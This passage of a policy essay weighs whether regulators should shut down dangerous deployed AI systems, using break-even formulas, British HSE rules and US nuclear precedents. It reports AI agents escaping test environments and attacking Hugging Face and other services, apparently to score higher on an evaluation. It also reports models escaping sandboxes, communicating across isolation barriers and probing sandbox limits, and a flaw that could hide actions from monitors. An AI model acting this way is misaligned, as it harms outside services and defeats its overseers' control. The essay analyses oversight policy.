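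### Would the rival change its conduct?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stopped. The comparison fits only if neither side's choice affects the other's, but in practice a rival can watch what the company does and respond.

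In the earlier case, the rival's figure is 15 and stopping seems to make things worse by 0.5. Suppose the rival has as many users as the company and might follow it in stopping. If both stop, together they prevent 25. If the rival follows with probability *q*, the expected benefit of the company's stopping is 25*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is more than about 2%. So even a small chance of influencing the rival can outweigh the harm from users who move to it.

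Stopping could also make the rival less careful. With the rival at 12, the two systems together do 22 units of harm, and if the company stops, the rival alone does 1.7 × 12 = 20.4. But if the rival responds to its new business by loosening its safeguards, so that its figure rises from 12 to 13, the total becomes 1.7 × 13 = 22.1, which cancels the whole benefit of stopping.

Nobody has cleanly tested which response is more likely. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* argues that a pause by Anthropic would have a huge impact and that it is "far from obvious" that worse actors would simply move ahead, but the scenario is imagined. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants American developers to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown.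 He would resume, as slowly as possible, if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and Amodei are arguing about research over many years, so neither view applies directly to a company deciding whether to switch off one product.

There is some evidence that developers copy each other. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, though he suspects some recruits name a safety practice because they want to fit in. He also says that Anthropic's attempt to build advanced AI encourages others to race. If both are right, rivals respond to good and bad examples alike, and a company can't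 assume that stopping would have no effect on them.

A company can raise the chance that others follow by promising to stop if they do. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, describes a pledge Anthropic made in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. The writer calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". He has a point about requiring every rival to agree, since one refusal releases everybody. An offer to two or three named competitors, with outside inspectors to confirm that each has stopped, would be harder to get out of.

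### The claim that defenders need the system

A company may add that its model is dangerous because it is good at finding security flaws, and that defenders need it for the same reason. In the opening example, an electricity company uses the model to watch for intruders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the argument more generally, describing a "defender's window" in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. If a regulator shuts the model down during that window, attackers will get something equivalent later and find the flaws still there.

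The usual reply is that this supports keeping the model available to selected defenders, but not to everyone. The US government took roughly that approach in June, when it restored access to Mythos 5 for critical infrastructure organisations first.

OpenAI disagrees with a narrow version of this. In its cybersecurity action plan, it opposes both unrestricted release and confining the strongest cyber abilities to a small number of selected organisations, citing ageing systems, inconsistent patching and flaws in widely used open-source software. The people who could fix these problems are spread across many thousands of places, including small firms and volunteer projects, and a list of a hundred trusted organisations would leave most of them out. A developer could respond by checking and admitting more defenders, but that takes staff and time. Each extra account is also one more that an attacker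 might steal, so the list can't grow without limit.

OpenAI also argues in its plan that criminals can do real harm with less advanced models. If so, shutting down the best model would hinder them less than it seems. But defenders may also be able to manage with less advanced models, so the company should have to show what defenders can find with its strongest model that they would miss with the next strongest.

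One discovery in 2026 suggests that defenders can benefit from a dangerous model without having access to it. In September, OpenAI tested its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of a closed research environment. The agents led OpenAI to a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much popular web software, and OpenAI reported it to Brotli's maintainers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the maintainers had fixed the fault in the source code in February, without knowing it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. The delay in protecting users therefore came from distributing the repair as well as from finding the flaw.

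OpenAI was checking software it used itself, so a search like this wouldn't cover a power company's control system. The power company would need someone to run the model on its network, which could be a trusted contractor or its own staff under supervision.

Finally, a temporary advantage supports running the system only while the advantage lasts. A company that relies on the defender's window should say when it expects the window to close and report how many flaws defenders have repaired in the meantime.

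### What developers' frameworks allow

Some developers' safety frameworks already contain the rival argument. GovAI found clauses in them that let a developer lower its safeguards to match a competitor's. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

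OpenAI can meet the last condition and still increase total expected harm. Suppose a rival releases a model with an expected harm of 12, and OpenAI loosens its safeguards so that its own model's expected harm rises from 5 to 10. OpenAI is still more protective than the rival, but total expected harm has risen by 5. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

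OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mostly concerns what has to happen before a model goes on sale. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and another before release to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

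A product already on sale has passed all these reviews. The part of OpenAI's published rules most directly relevant to such a product is the section of its *Frontier Governance Framework* on detecting, investigating and responding to critical safety incidents. A regulator deciding whether to accept a justification for continued operation would want that section to list the findings that would lead OpenAI to withdraw a product. It would also want to know whether a rival's behaviour could change that decision.

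### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 while their rivals carried on. In August, OpenAI paused part of its *reinforcement learning* (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards it for good results. In November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

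| Case | What stopped | What stayed on sale | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Existing products | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model had critical cyber abilities |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | Existing products | 11 days, from September 20 to October 1 | A model found a way out of its closed training environment |
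| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of the model | Existing products | OpenAI gave no release date | The model fell short of its safety standards |
| Anthropic, next Claude model | Start of pretraining | All current Claude models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Time to protect the weights better and improve alignment |

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused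 AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products continued throughout.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed during the August pause. New monitoring increases the computing needed for the monitored activity by roughly 20%. If the monitoring raises its most serious alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. This rule is stricter than anything in the companies' public arguments about running products, but it applies to research, where a mistaken pause delays OpenAI's work without affecting its customers.

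OpenAI's September pause began after a model used a configuration error to get out of an "offline world", a stored copy of the web in which the company trains its models. The company then had its agents attack its defences, and they escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not disclose the resumption until October 23, so for three weeks the public could not know the pause was over.

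OpenAI also placed limits in July on an internal model built to work on one task for a long time. Earlier models would stop when they reached the edge of their *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access, but OpenAI found that this one often kept looking for ways to act outside it. Because the model was internal, the limits took nothing away from customers.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much easier it is to hold back a model than to withdraw one after release. OpenAI decided in September to hold it back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company gave up sales it had hoped for and perhaps some of its lead, but nobody depended on the model yet. If OpenAI had found the same problems a month after release, it would have faced all the arguments for leaving a system on.

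Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the six-week delay didn't affect Anthropic's current models. The company says no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose about half its lead in a six-week delay.

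Outsiders can't check much of this. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. In October, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its filing to go public. The blogger takes this as evidence that the schedule did slip, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. He adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

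These pauses count against the idea that no company can slow down alone. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI complains that pausing puts it at a competitive disadvantage and uses this to argue for common standards. It still paused without them. But the pauses don't show that either company would take a profitable product off the market while its rivals kept selling theirs. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after a government order.

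### Do companies explain away warning signs?

Critics of the industry doubt that companies would shut down a product when it mattered. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off products that bring in revenue. It says that when developers observed AI systems planning to steal their own weights, they kept the models online and found a reason to dismiss each incident, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived.

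Either reason can be good. A model that tries to copy itself in an artificial test and fails is less alarming than one that succeeds in ordinary use. But neither reason is permanent. Incompetence stops being reassuring as models improve, so a company that relies on it should say what level of competence would change its mind, and keep testing for that level. The critics are right if the company moves the level each time a model reaches it.

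The events of 2026 contradict the broadest form of the charge. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped work, spent heavily on monitoring and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It didn't dismiss the attack as a product of the test set-up, although the models were being tested with reduced safeguards. It paused work again in September over an incident it described as contained.

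Other evidence favours the critics. Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous, and didn't monitor every training run in which models used tools. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its production systems, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI also decided for itself when its defences were good enough to resume, and Anthropic will do the same in January.

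The critics' main point was about revenue, and there is less evidence on that. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. If he is right, that was a real sacrifice, but Anthropic made it before general release. Zvi thinks the company is sometimes willing to do the right thing against its own interests and sometimes isn't. A regulator can't rely on that willingness when a company with millions of paying customers says that stopping would only help its rivals.

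## Comparing the cost of stopping with the cost of continuing

The regulator in the opening example now has some idea how dangerous the model is, and how much the hospital group, the electricity company and ordinary users would lose without it. The losses from stopping the model are nearly certain but limited. Leaving it on will probably cause no losses, but it could cause much larger ones. To compare the two options, the regulator needs some arithmetic and a rule for deciding.

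### The break-even probability

Suppose stopping costs a one-off sum *S*, for refunds and emergency work, plus *c* a day for *T* days. If the system stays on, there is a probability *p* that it causes a disaster during those days, with a loss *L*. A shutdown removes only a share *e* of that risk, because attackers may have other models or a stolen copy of this one. Stopping therefore costs *S* + *cT* and prevents an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. The two are equal when

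*p* = (*S* + *cT*) / (*eL*)

This is the *break-even probability*. If the true probability is higher, stopping has the lower expected cost. If it is lower, continuing does.

As an example with invented figures, if *S* is $200 million, *c* is $50 million a day and the stop lasts 30 days, stopping costs 200 + (30 × 50) = $1,700 million. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the shutdown removes all the risk, the break-even probability is 0.17%, or about 1 in 590. An operator who is 99.8% sure that nothing will go wrong would still be making a mistake by continuing, because the remaining 0.2% risk is above the break-even probability.

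The 0.17% applies only to those 30 days. A system that stayed that dangerous for a year would have about a 2% chance of causing the disaster. An assessor who compares a yearly probability with the cost of a one-month stop makes the case for stopping look about 12 times stronger than it is.

The share *e* matters as much as the size of the disaster. In the earlier extortion example, criminals could carry out 30 of the 40 extra attacks with other models, so *e* would be a quarter and the break-even probability would rise to 0.68%. If users would move to a rival's more dangerous system, *e* can be negative, and stopping is then never worthwhile on this calculation.

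### What a fallback is worth

If customers have prepared fallbacks that cut the daily cost from $50 million to $10 million, the 30-day stop costs $500 million and the break-even probability falls to 0.05%. If stopping removes only half the risk, the break-even probability is 0.1%.

Suppose the danger over the 30 days is 0.1% and a shutdown would remove all of it. The expected loss from continuing is then $1 billion. Without the fallbacks, stopping costs $1.7 billion, so the regulator should leave the system on. With them, stopping costs $500 million, so the regulator should shut it down. The right decision therefore depends on whether customers set up fallbacks beforehand, even though the model is equally dangerous either way.

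In this example, the fallbacks save $500 million, the difference between the $1 billion expected loss and the cost of a prepared stop. If there is a 10% chance each year of facing such a decision, the fallbacks are worth up to $50 million a year. If the danger were 1% instead, the regulator would stop the system with or without the fallbacks, so they would save $1.2 billion and be worth up to $120 million a year.

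An operator has the strongest case for keeping its system running when its customers are least prepared for a shutdown, as with the hospital group that let its nurses go. A regulator could count only the harm a shutdown would cause if customers had prepared well, but patients would still suffer the actual harm. It seems better to base today's decision on the actual harm and to deal separately with whoever neglected the fallback.

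### Costs that the formula leaves out

Shutting down a risky AI system may itself kill people. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, expects operators to consider whether a safety measure creates dangers of its own, for instance by activating when it shouldn't. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that if a measure moves risk onto other people, assessors should subtract the added risk from the measure's benefits.

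American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they judge safety policies (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). If the 30-day stop would cause 20 deaths, that adds $200 million to its cost and raises the break-even probability from 0.17% to 0.19%. People who dislike putting a price on a life can compare expected deaths instead. A 0.02% chance of 100,000 deaths is equivalent to 20 expected deaths, the same number the stop would cause. Stopping the system would still be hard to defend in public, because the people who died as a result could be identified, while the disaster it was meant to prevent would probably never have happened anyway.

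The formula includes everyone's costs, while the company deciding whether to stop looks mainly at its own. Say the company bears $800 million of the $1.7 billion and its customers bear the rest. A disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, perhaps $50 billion. Its break-even probability is therefore 0.8/50, or 1.6%, more than nine times the figure for society. If the true probability were 0.5%, stopping would be better for society, but the company's managers could calculate honestly and still decide to continue.

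Jones believes that the actions of AI developers have "clearly huge externalities", meaning costs or benefits that fall on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* models a similar problem, in which private developers of an environmentally valuable resource invest more than is best for society. Officials may instead be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but probably not for sales lost to an unnecessary stop.

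Finally, the daily cost of stopping may not stay at $50 million. If growing dependence raises it by 5% a month, it will be about $90 million after a year, and the break-even probability will be 0.29%. A regulator facing a constant danger of 0.2% should stop the system today but would be right to leave it on a year later. Because a year's delay would strengthen the operator's case for continuing, the regulator should count the higher cost of stopping later as part of the cost of waiting now.

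### Suspending the system while evidence comes in

So far the choice has been between stopping the system for 30 days and not stopping it. A regulator can also suspend it for a week, look at new evidence and decide again. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *quasi-option value*. The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which studied decisions to develop natural land. A developer who waits can still build next year, but can't restore the land after building on it and learning that it was worth more untouched. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment can't be reversed and waiting offers a real chance of learning something.

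Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers' finding is serious and a 90% chance that it is trivial, and that a week of tests will show which it is. The probability of disaster over 30 days is 0.01% if the finding is trivial and either 1% or 5% if it is serious. The best policy depends on which of those two figures is right. The other figures are the same as in the original example, without the fallbacks.

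| Policy | Expected cost if "serious" means 1% | Expected cost if "serious" means 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on for 30 days | $1.09 billion | $5.09 billion |
| Stop for 30 days | $1.70 billion | $1.70 billion |
| Leave on during a week of tests, then stop if serious | $0.46 billion | $1.39 billion |
| Suspend during a week of tests, then restore if trivial | $0.73 billion | $0.73 billion |

When "serious" means 5%, the average probability of disaster is about 0.51%, three times the break-even figure, so the simple formula favours the full 30-day stop. Suspending the system for a week of tests costs less than half as much as the full stop, because nine times out of ten the service comes back after seven days. The difference, about $970 million, is the quasi-option value of the suspension. When "serious" means 1%, the regulator does better to leave the system on during the tests, because the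 risk of running it for a week costs less than a week without the service.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone builds. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Laboratory tests of a model, like those Anthropic ran while Fable 5 was suspended, fit that assumption. Evidence about how criminals actually use a model comes only from a running service, so a suspension delays it. If nobody tests the model during a suspension, the suspension has a cost but no quasi-option value.

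Stopping an AI system and keeping it running can both cause irreversible harm. The OECD points out that a policy's costs, as well as its benefits, may be irreversible. A patient's death during a suspension is a clear example. The argument for a short suspension is strongest when customers can catch up afterwards on whatever they missed.

### Limits, gross disproportion and precaution

Minimising expected cost is only one way to decide, and many people reject it when the stakes are high. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* objects that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any danger. The people in danger may also get none of the benefit. For example, the small firms that criminals would attack don't use the hospital's referral tool.

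A defender of expected cost can answer that every rule trades danger against benefit, and that this one at least makes the terms of the trade explicit. Someone who dreads catastrophes can account for that by giving them extra weight. Tripling *L*, for example, lowers the break-even probability to 0.057%. The extra weight doesn't address the unfairness, however.

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and usually asks for no further action on those in the bottom region. People will tolerate risks in the middle region in return for a benefit, provided the risks are properly assessed and kept as low as reasonably practicable. For a member of the public, HSE sets this middle region between a 1 in a million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. It also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable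 if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Its example is a chemical plant that continues to operate next to a housing estate.

Applying the limits gives a very different answer from comparing expected costs. Suppose the disaster would kill 100,000 people in a country of 70 million, and the system runs all year at the break-even probability, about 2% a year. Each person's chance of death is then about 1 in 35,000, which is within the individual limit. But 2% a year is about 100 times the limit for an accident with 50 or more deaths. Under that limit, the regulator would have to stop the system at a probability of about 0.0016% over 30 days, whether or not there was a fallback, because the limit doesn't take the cost of stopping into account.

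HSE acknowledges the main complaint about limits, that assessors end up judging worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality" and overestimate the risk. This could easily happen with AI, because an assessor could imagine a way for almost any capable model to contribute to 50 deaths and then put the frequency above 1 in 5,000. HSE's figures came from major industrial sites, and it warns that they may not suit very different risks.

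An argument for limits is that an operator who exceeds one has to reduce the danger and can't just point to how much its customers like the product. HSE allows an activity to be retained for "exceptional reasons", and a hospital with no alternative might qualify. If a regulator hasn't decided beforehand what counts as exceptional, every operator will claim to qualify. HSE also recognises that refusing permission for new houses near a chemical plant is cheaper than making existing ones safer. For the same reason, a regulator can reasonably be stricter about releasing a model than about leaving one in service.

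#### Gross disproportion

In the middle region, British law requires an operator to take a safety measure unless its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the risk it removes. A cost that only slightly outweighs the benefit is not enough to justify leaving the measure out. The ONR guide traces this test to a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board, and reduces it to asking what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. The regulator does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure.

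UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from the pipeline industry, turns the test into a formula. A measure isn't worth taking if its costs divided by its benefits exceed a "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for choosing the factor, but some of its inspectors start from 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. They apply it to safety measures in a plant that keeps running, so applying it to a shutdown is an extension of the test. Dividing the break-even probability by the factor gives these results:

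| Rule | Stop above this 30-day probability | With the fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 2 | 0.085% | 0.025% |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | 0.017% | 0.005% |
| HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths | 0.0016% | 0.0016% |

At the 0.1% danger used earlier, only the expected-cost rule favours leaving the system on, and only without the fallbacks.

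Critics say the test makes safety too expensive. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* blamed an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, define what risk is tolerable. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, the lawyer Nail (2025) expects the review to affect health and safety law well beyond the nuclear industry. The government is taking forward all the review's recommendations and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

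The factor is well justified when the operator supplies the figures, because an operator who wants to avoid a measure will tend to overestimate its cost. It is less justified when much of the cost falls on patients. Under HSE's rule about transferred risk, the assessor subtracts the 20 deaths from the benefits of stopping before applying the factor. With a factor of 10, this gives a threshold of 0.037%. The threshold would be only 0.017% if the assessor carelessly priced the deaths at $200 million and added them to the cost of stopping, because the danger avoided would then need to be only a tenth as large as that total.

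#### Precaution

A precautionary rule gives more weight to how bad the harm could be than to how likely it is. HSE accepts that this may sometimes be necessary when the risk is uncertain. The case for it is clearest when the harm is irreversible and would leave no one able to learn from the mistake.

In the example, the answer therefore depends on what kind of harm the $1 trillion represents. Companies and insurers can recover from a wave of extortion, even a very expensive one, so precaution adds little to the earlier calculations. If the danger is that the system permanently escapes human control, a strict precautionary rule requires stopping it whether the probability is 0.17% or 0.0017%.

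Taken literally, the rule would apply to nearly every technology, because someone can imagine each one causing an irreversible catastrophe. The shutdown would also do irreversible harm, even if only to a few patients. A more defensible version applies only when there is evidence for a particular route to the catastrophe, and when society could recover from the harm done by stopping but not from the harm done by continuing. Even then, it supports suspending the system more readily than withdrawing it. HSE calls its approach "inherently precautionary" but still requires its measures to be proportionate.

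### How much the assumptions matter

Economists have compared AI's benefits with catastrophic risk on a much larger scale. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% annual chance of ending humanity. In his simple model, the AI is worth running as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The ratio is 10 at a 1% risk, so the AI is worth starting, but at a 2% risk it falls to 5, below the threshold of six, and it is best to shut the AI down at once.

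How long to run the AI at the 1% annual risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (log utility), the best choice is to continue for 40 years. The chance of extinction would be one in three, and people would be 55 times richer if they survived. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones describes both annual risks as "completely made up".

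His richer model has a single, one-off risk of extinction, and the highest risk worth taking is in effect a break-even probability.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth hardly changes the lower figures. At a risk aversion of 2, it raises the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Longer lives make a much bigger difference because they are "in the same units" as the danger. This is a reason to treat a hospital's case for continuing to run a model differently from a software company's. An assessor can compare the lives a model saves directly with the lives it endangers, but beyond a certain point, more revenue adds little to the case.

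All of these cutoffs are far too generous for a single product, because Jones is asking about AI as a whole. No one expects 30 more days of one model to raise living standards by 10%. His simple model also has no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds growth from other sources and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk. A fallback similarly weakens the case for leaving one system on.

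In his 2025 paper, Jones calculates how much a country should spend each year to reduce the danger. If the risk of extinction is 1% over about a decade and spending could halve it, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP, even if nobody cares about future generations. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. A small *p* combined with a small *e* has the same effect in the break-even formula.

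The formula is also hard to apply to extinction. If each of about 340 million Americans is valued at $10 million, *L* is $3,400 trillion, and the $1.7 billion stop breaks even at a probability of one in two million. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from zero. On these figures, anyone who can describe a halfway plausible route to extinction can justify the stop, so the argument has to be about the evidence for that route.

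### When nobody can estimate the probability

Experts who study the same finding may put the probability of disaster anywhere between 0.08% and 0.5%. The original break-even figure of 0.17% lies inside that range, so they will disagree about whether to stop. Preparing fallbacks can settle such a dispute when more research might not. Here the fallbacks lower the break-even figure to 0.05%, which is below the whole range, so even the most optimistic expert should agree to stop.

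Break-even reasoning helps here because the regulator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below a given figure. It can ask the operator to show that the chance of disaster over 30 days is below 1 in 590. A clean record won't be enough, because by the rule of thumb used earlier for sampling conversations, the operator would need about 1,800 months, or 150 years, without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance is that low. The operator has to rely on evidence about how the disaster would happen and what would prevent it.

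The size of the loss is often as uncertain as its probability. The break-even probability is 1.7% if *L* is $100 billion and 0.017% if *L* is $10 trillion. An assessor who gives a range for the probability but a single figure for the loss therefore understates the uncertainty.

Another approach is to set a limit on the danger before any dispute begins. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines such caps and notes that 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. That is more than 500 times HSE's limit for an industrial accident with 50 deaths, and the outcome would be far worse. The two limits have different purposes, but a chemical plant regulator would find the AI figure very high.

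Gan separates the danger of operating the current model, called *state hazard*, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, called *step hazard*. State hazard builds up every month the model is in use. A pause in development, such as Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, removes step hazard while it lasts but leaves state hazard in place.

If a stop must last until the danger falls below a ceiling, it could be very long. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety work. Even if the developer used all its computing power for safety research, it would need at least 17 months to get below the ceiling, or about twice as long if the research were half as productive. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator who keeps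 a system off "until it is safe enough" would be similarly unsure when it will return.

Enforcing a ceiling also requires someone to measure the danger, which nobody can do well. Gan points out that enforcing a rule against training new models only requires checking how the developer is using its computers. For a running system, a regulator could similarly limit things it can count, such as how many accounts can use a dangerous ability or how many successful bypasses the developer may record in a month. The limits would need to be strict enough that even a pessimistic expert would put the remaining danger below the break-even probability.

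## Allowing operation for a limited time

If a regulator thinks a system is too dangerous to leave alone but sees that its users aren't ready to lose it, it can give the operator written permission to continue until a set date. This is generally called a *waiver*, though nuclear regulators call it enforcement discretion and European law uses the terms derogation and authorisation. In the opening example, the hospital group was four trained nurses short on each shift and hoped to find them within three weeks. The regulator could close the model to the public at once and let the hospital keep using it until then.

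The permission should state who may use the system and for what, which extra precautions apply, when it expires and what would end it sooner. Someone also has to sign it and take responsibility for it. Above all, it should state what will have changed by the expiry date. If nothing has changed, the regulator will face the same choice about the same hospital and will probably make the same decision.

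### Running a reactor with a known fault

Among American nuclear engineers, a "justification for continued operation" is a plant owner's technical case for running a reactor in a condition that its licence would otherwise forbid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches technical specifications to each licence. These include *limiting conditions for operation*, the lowest levels of equipment performance at which the reactor can run safely. NRC rules require an owner who can't meet one of these conditions to shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit.

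Many of those remedies come with time limits. If one of a plant's emergency diesel generators fails, the owner typically has 72 hours to repair it before the plant must begin shutting down. The limit is in the licence, so nobody has to negotiate it during the failure. An AI developer and its regulator could agree similar limits in advance. For example, they might allow a model to run for an hour without its misuse monitoring, but not at all without its filter.

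When an owner finds a fault and doesn't know whether the equipment would still work in an emergency, its engineers make an *operability determination*. The inspectors' manual covers this in a chapter, NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), which the NRC still listed in 2026. The chapter includes a "presumption of operability", under which equipment that has passed its tests counts as working until there is a reason to doubt it. Once there is, the owner needs "reasonable assurance" that the equipment works, which is less than certainty.

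*To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, describes a reactor owner that discovers it has missed a six-monthly test of safety equipment and can't do the test while the reactor is running. If the equipment has always passed with ample margin, and there is no reason to think it would fail now, the owner is justified in continuing to run the reactor.

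That reasoning is harder to apply to an AI system's safeguards. A pump that passed its last ten tests will probably pass the next one, because nobody is trying to make it fail. Fable 5's safeguards also had a long test record, but Amazon's researchers reported a way around one within days of release. A good test record therefore supports a shorter period of permitted operation for a safeguard than for a pump.

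### When a shutdown would strain the grid

Occasionally, complying with a licence requirement would make people less safe. The NRC can then issue a *notice of enforcement discretion*, a decision to temporarily not enforce a particular requirement. NRC guidance allows one if compliance would cause an unnecessary *transient* (a rapid change in the reactor's operation that stresses equipment), require tests or adjustments that don't suit the plant's condition, or delay a start-up without benefiting health and safety. The only other ground is severe weather, when an unexpected shutdown could further weaken the electricity grid and so harm the public.

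In a worked example from the NRC, the weather is bad, the grid is fragile, and a plant's owner has missed a test that it normally does while the plant is shut down. Testing the reactor while it is running could easily cause an automatic shutdown, which would suddenly cut off its power to the grid. Shutting the plant down for the test would also remove that power. The owner may therefore ask to keep the plant running and postpone the test until the weather and the grid have recovered.

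This is the same kind of argument as the hospital's, and a careful safety regulator accepts it. The NRC says continued safe operation in severe weather is essential to a stable electricity supply. But it limits this discretion to cases that are ["temporary and nonrecurring"](#), and later NRC guidance adds that the owner must not have anticipated the problem. An owner who lets the same equipment decay every winter would meet neither condition. The notices are also rare. The country has more than 90 reactors, and NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists two notices for 2025, for Hope Creek in New Jersey and Virgil C. Summer in South Carolina.

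Unlike a storm, a hospital's dependence on a model doesn't end on its own. A regulator who applies the grid argument to an AI system therefore has to state in the permission when it ends, for example on the date the extra nurses start work.

### Davis-Besse

The NRC's best-known mistake with this kind of permission was at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio. The reactor sits in a steel vessel with a lid about six inches thick. Tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and guide the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. A bad enough crack could break off a nozzle and let cooling water escape.

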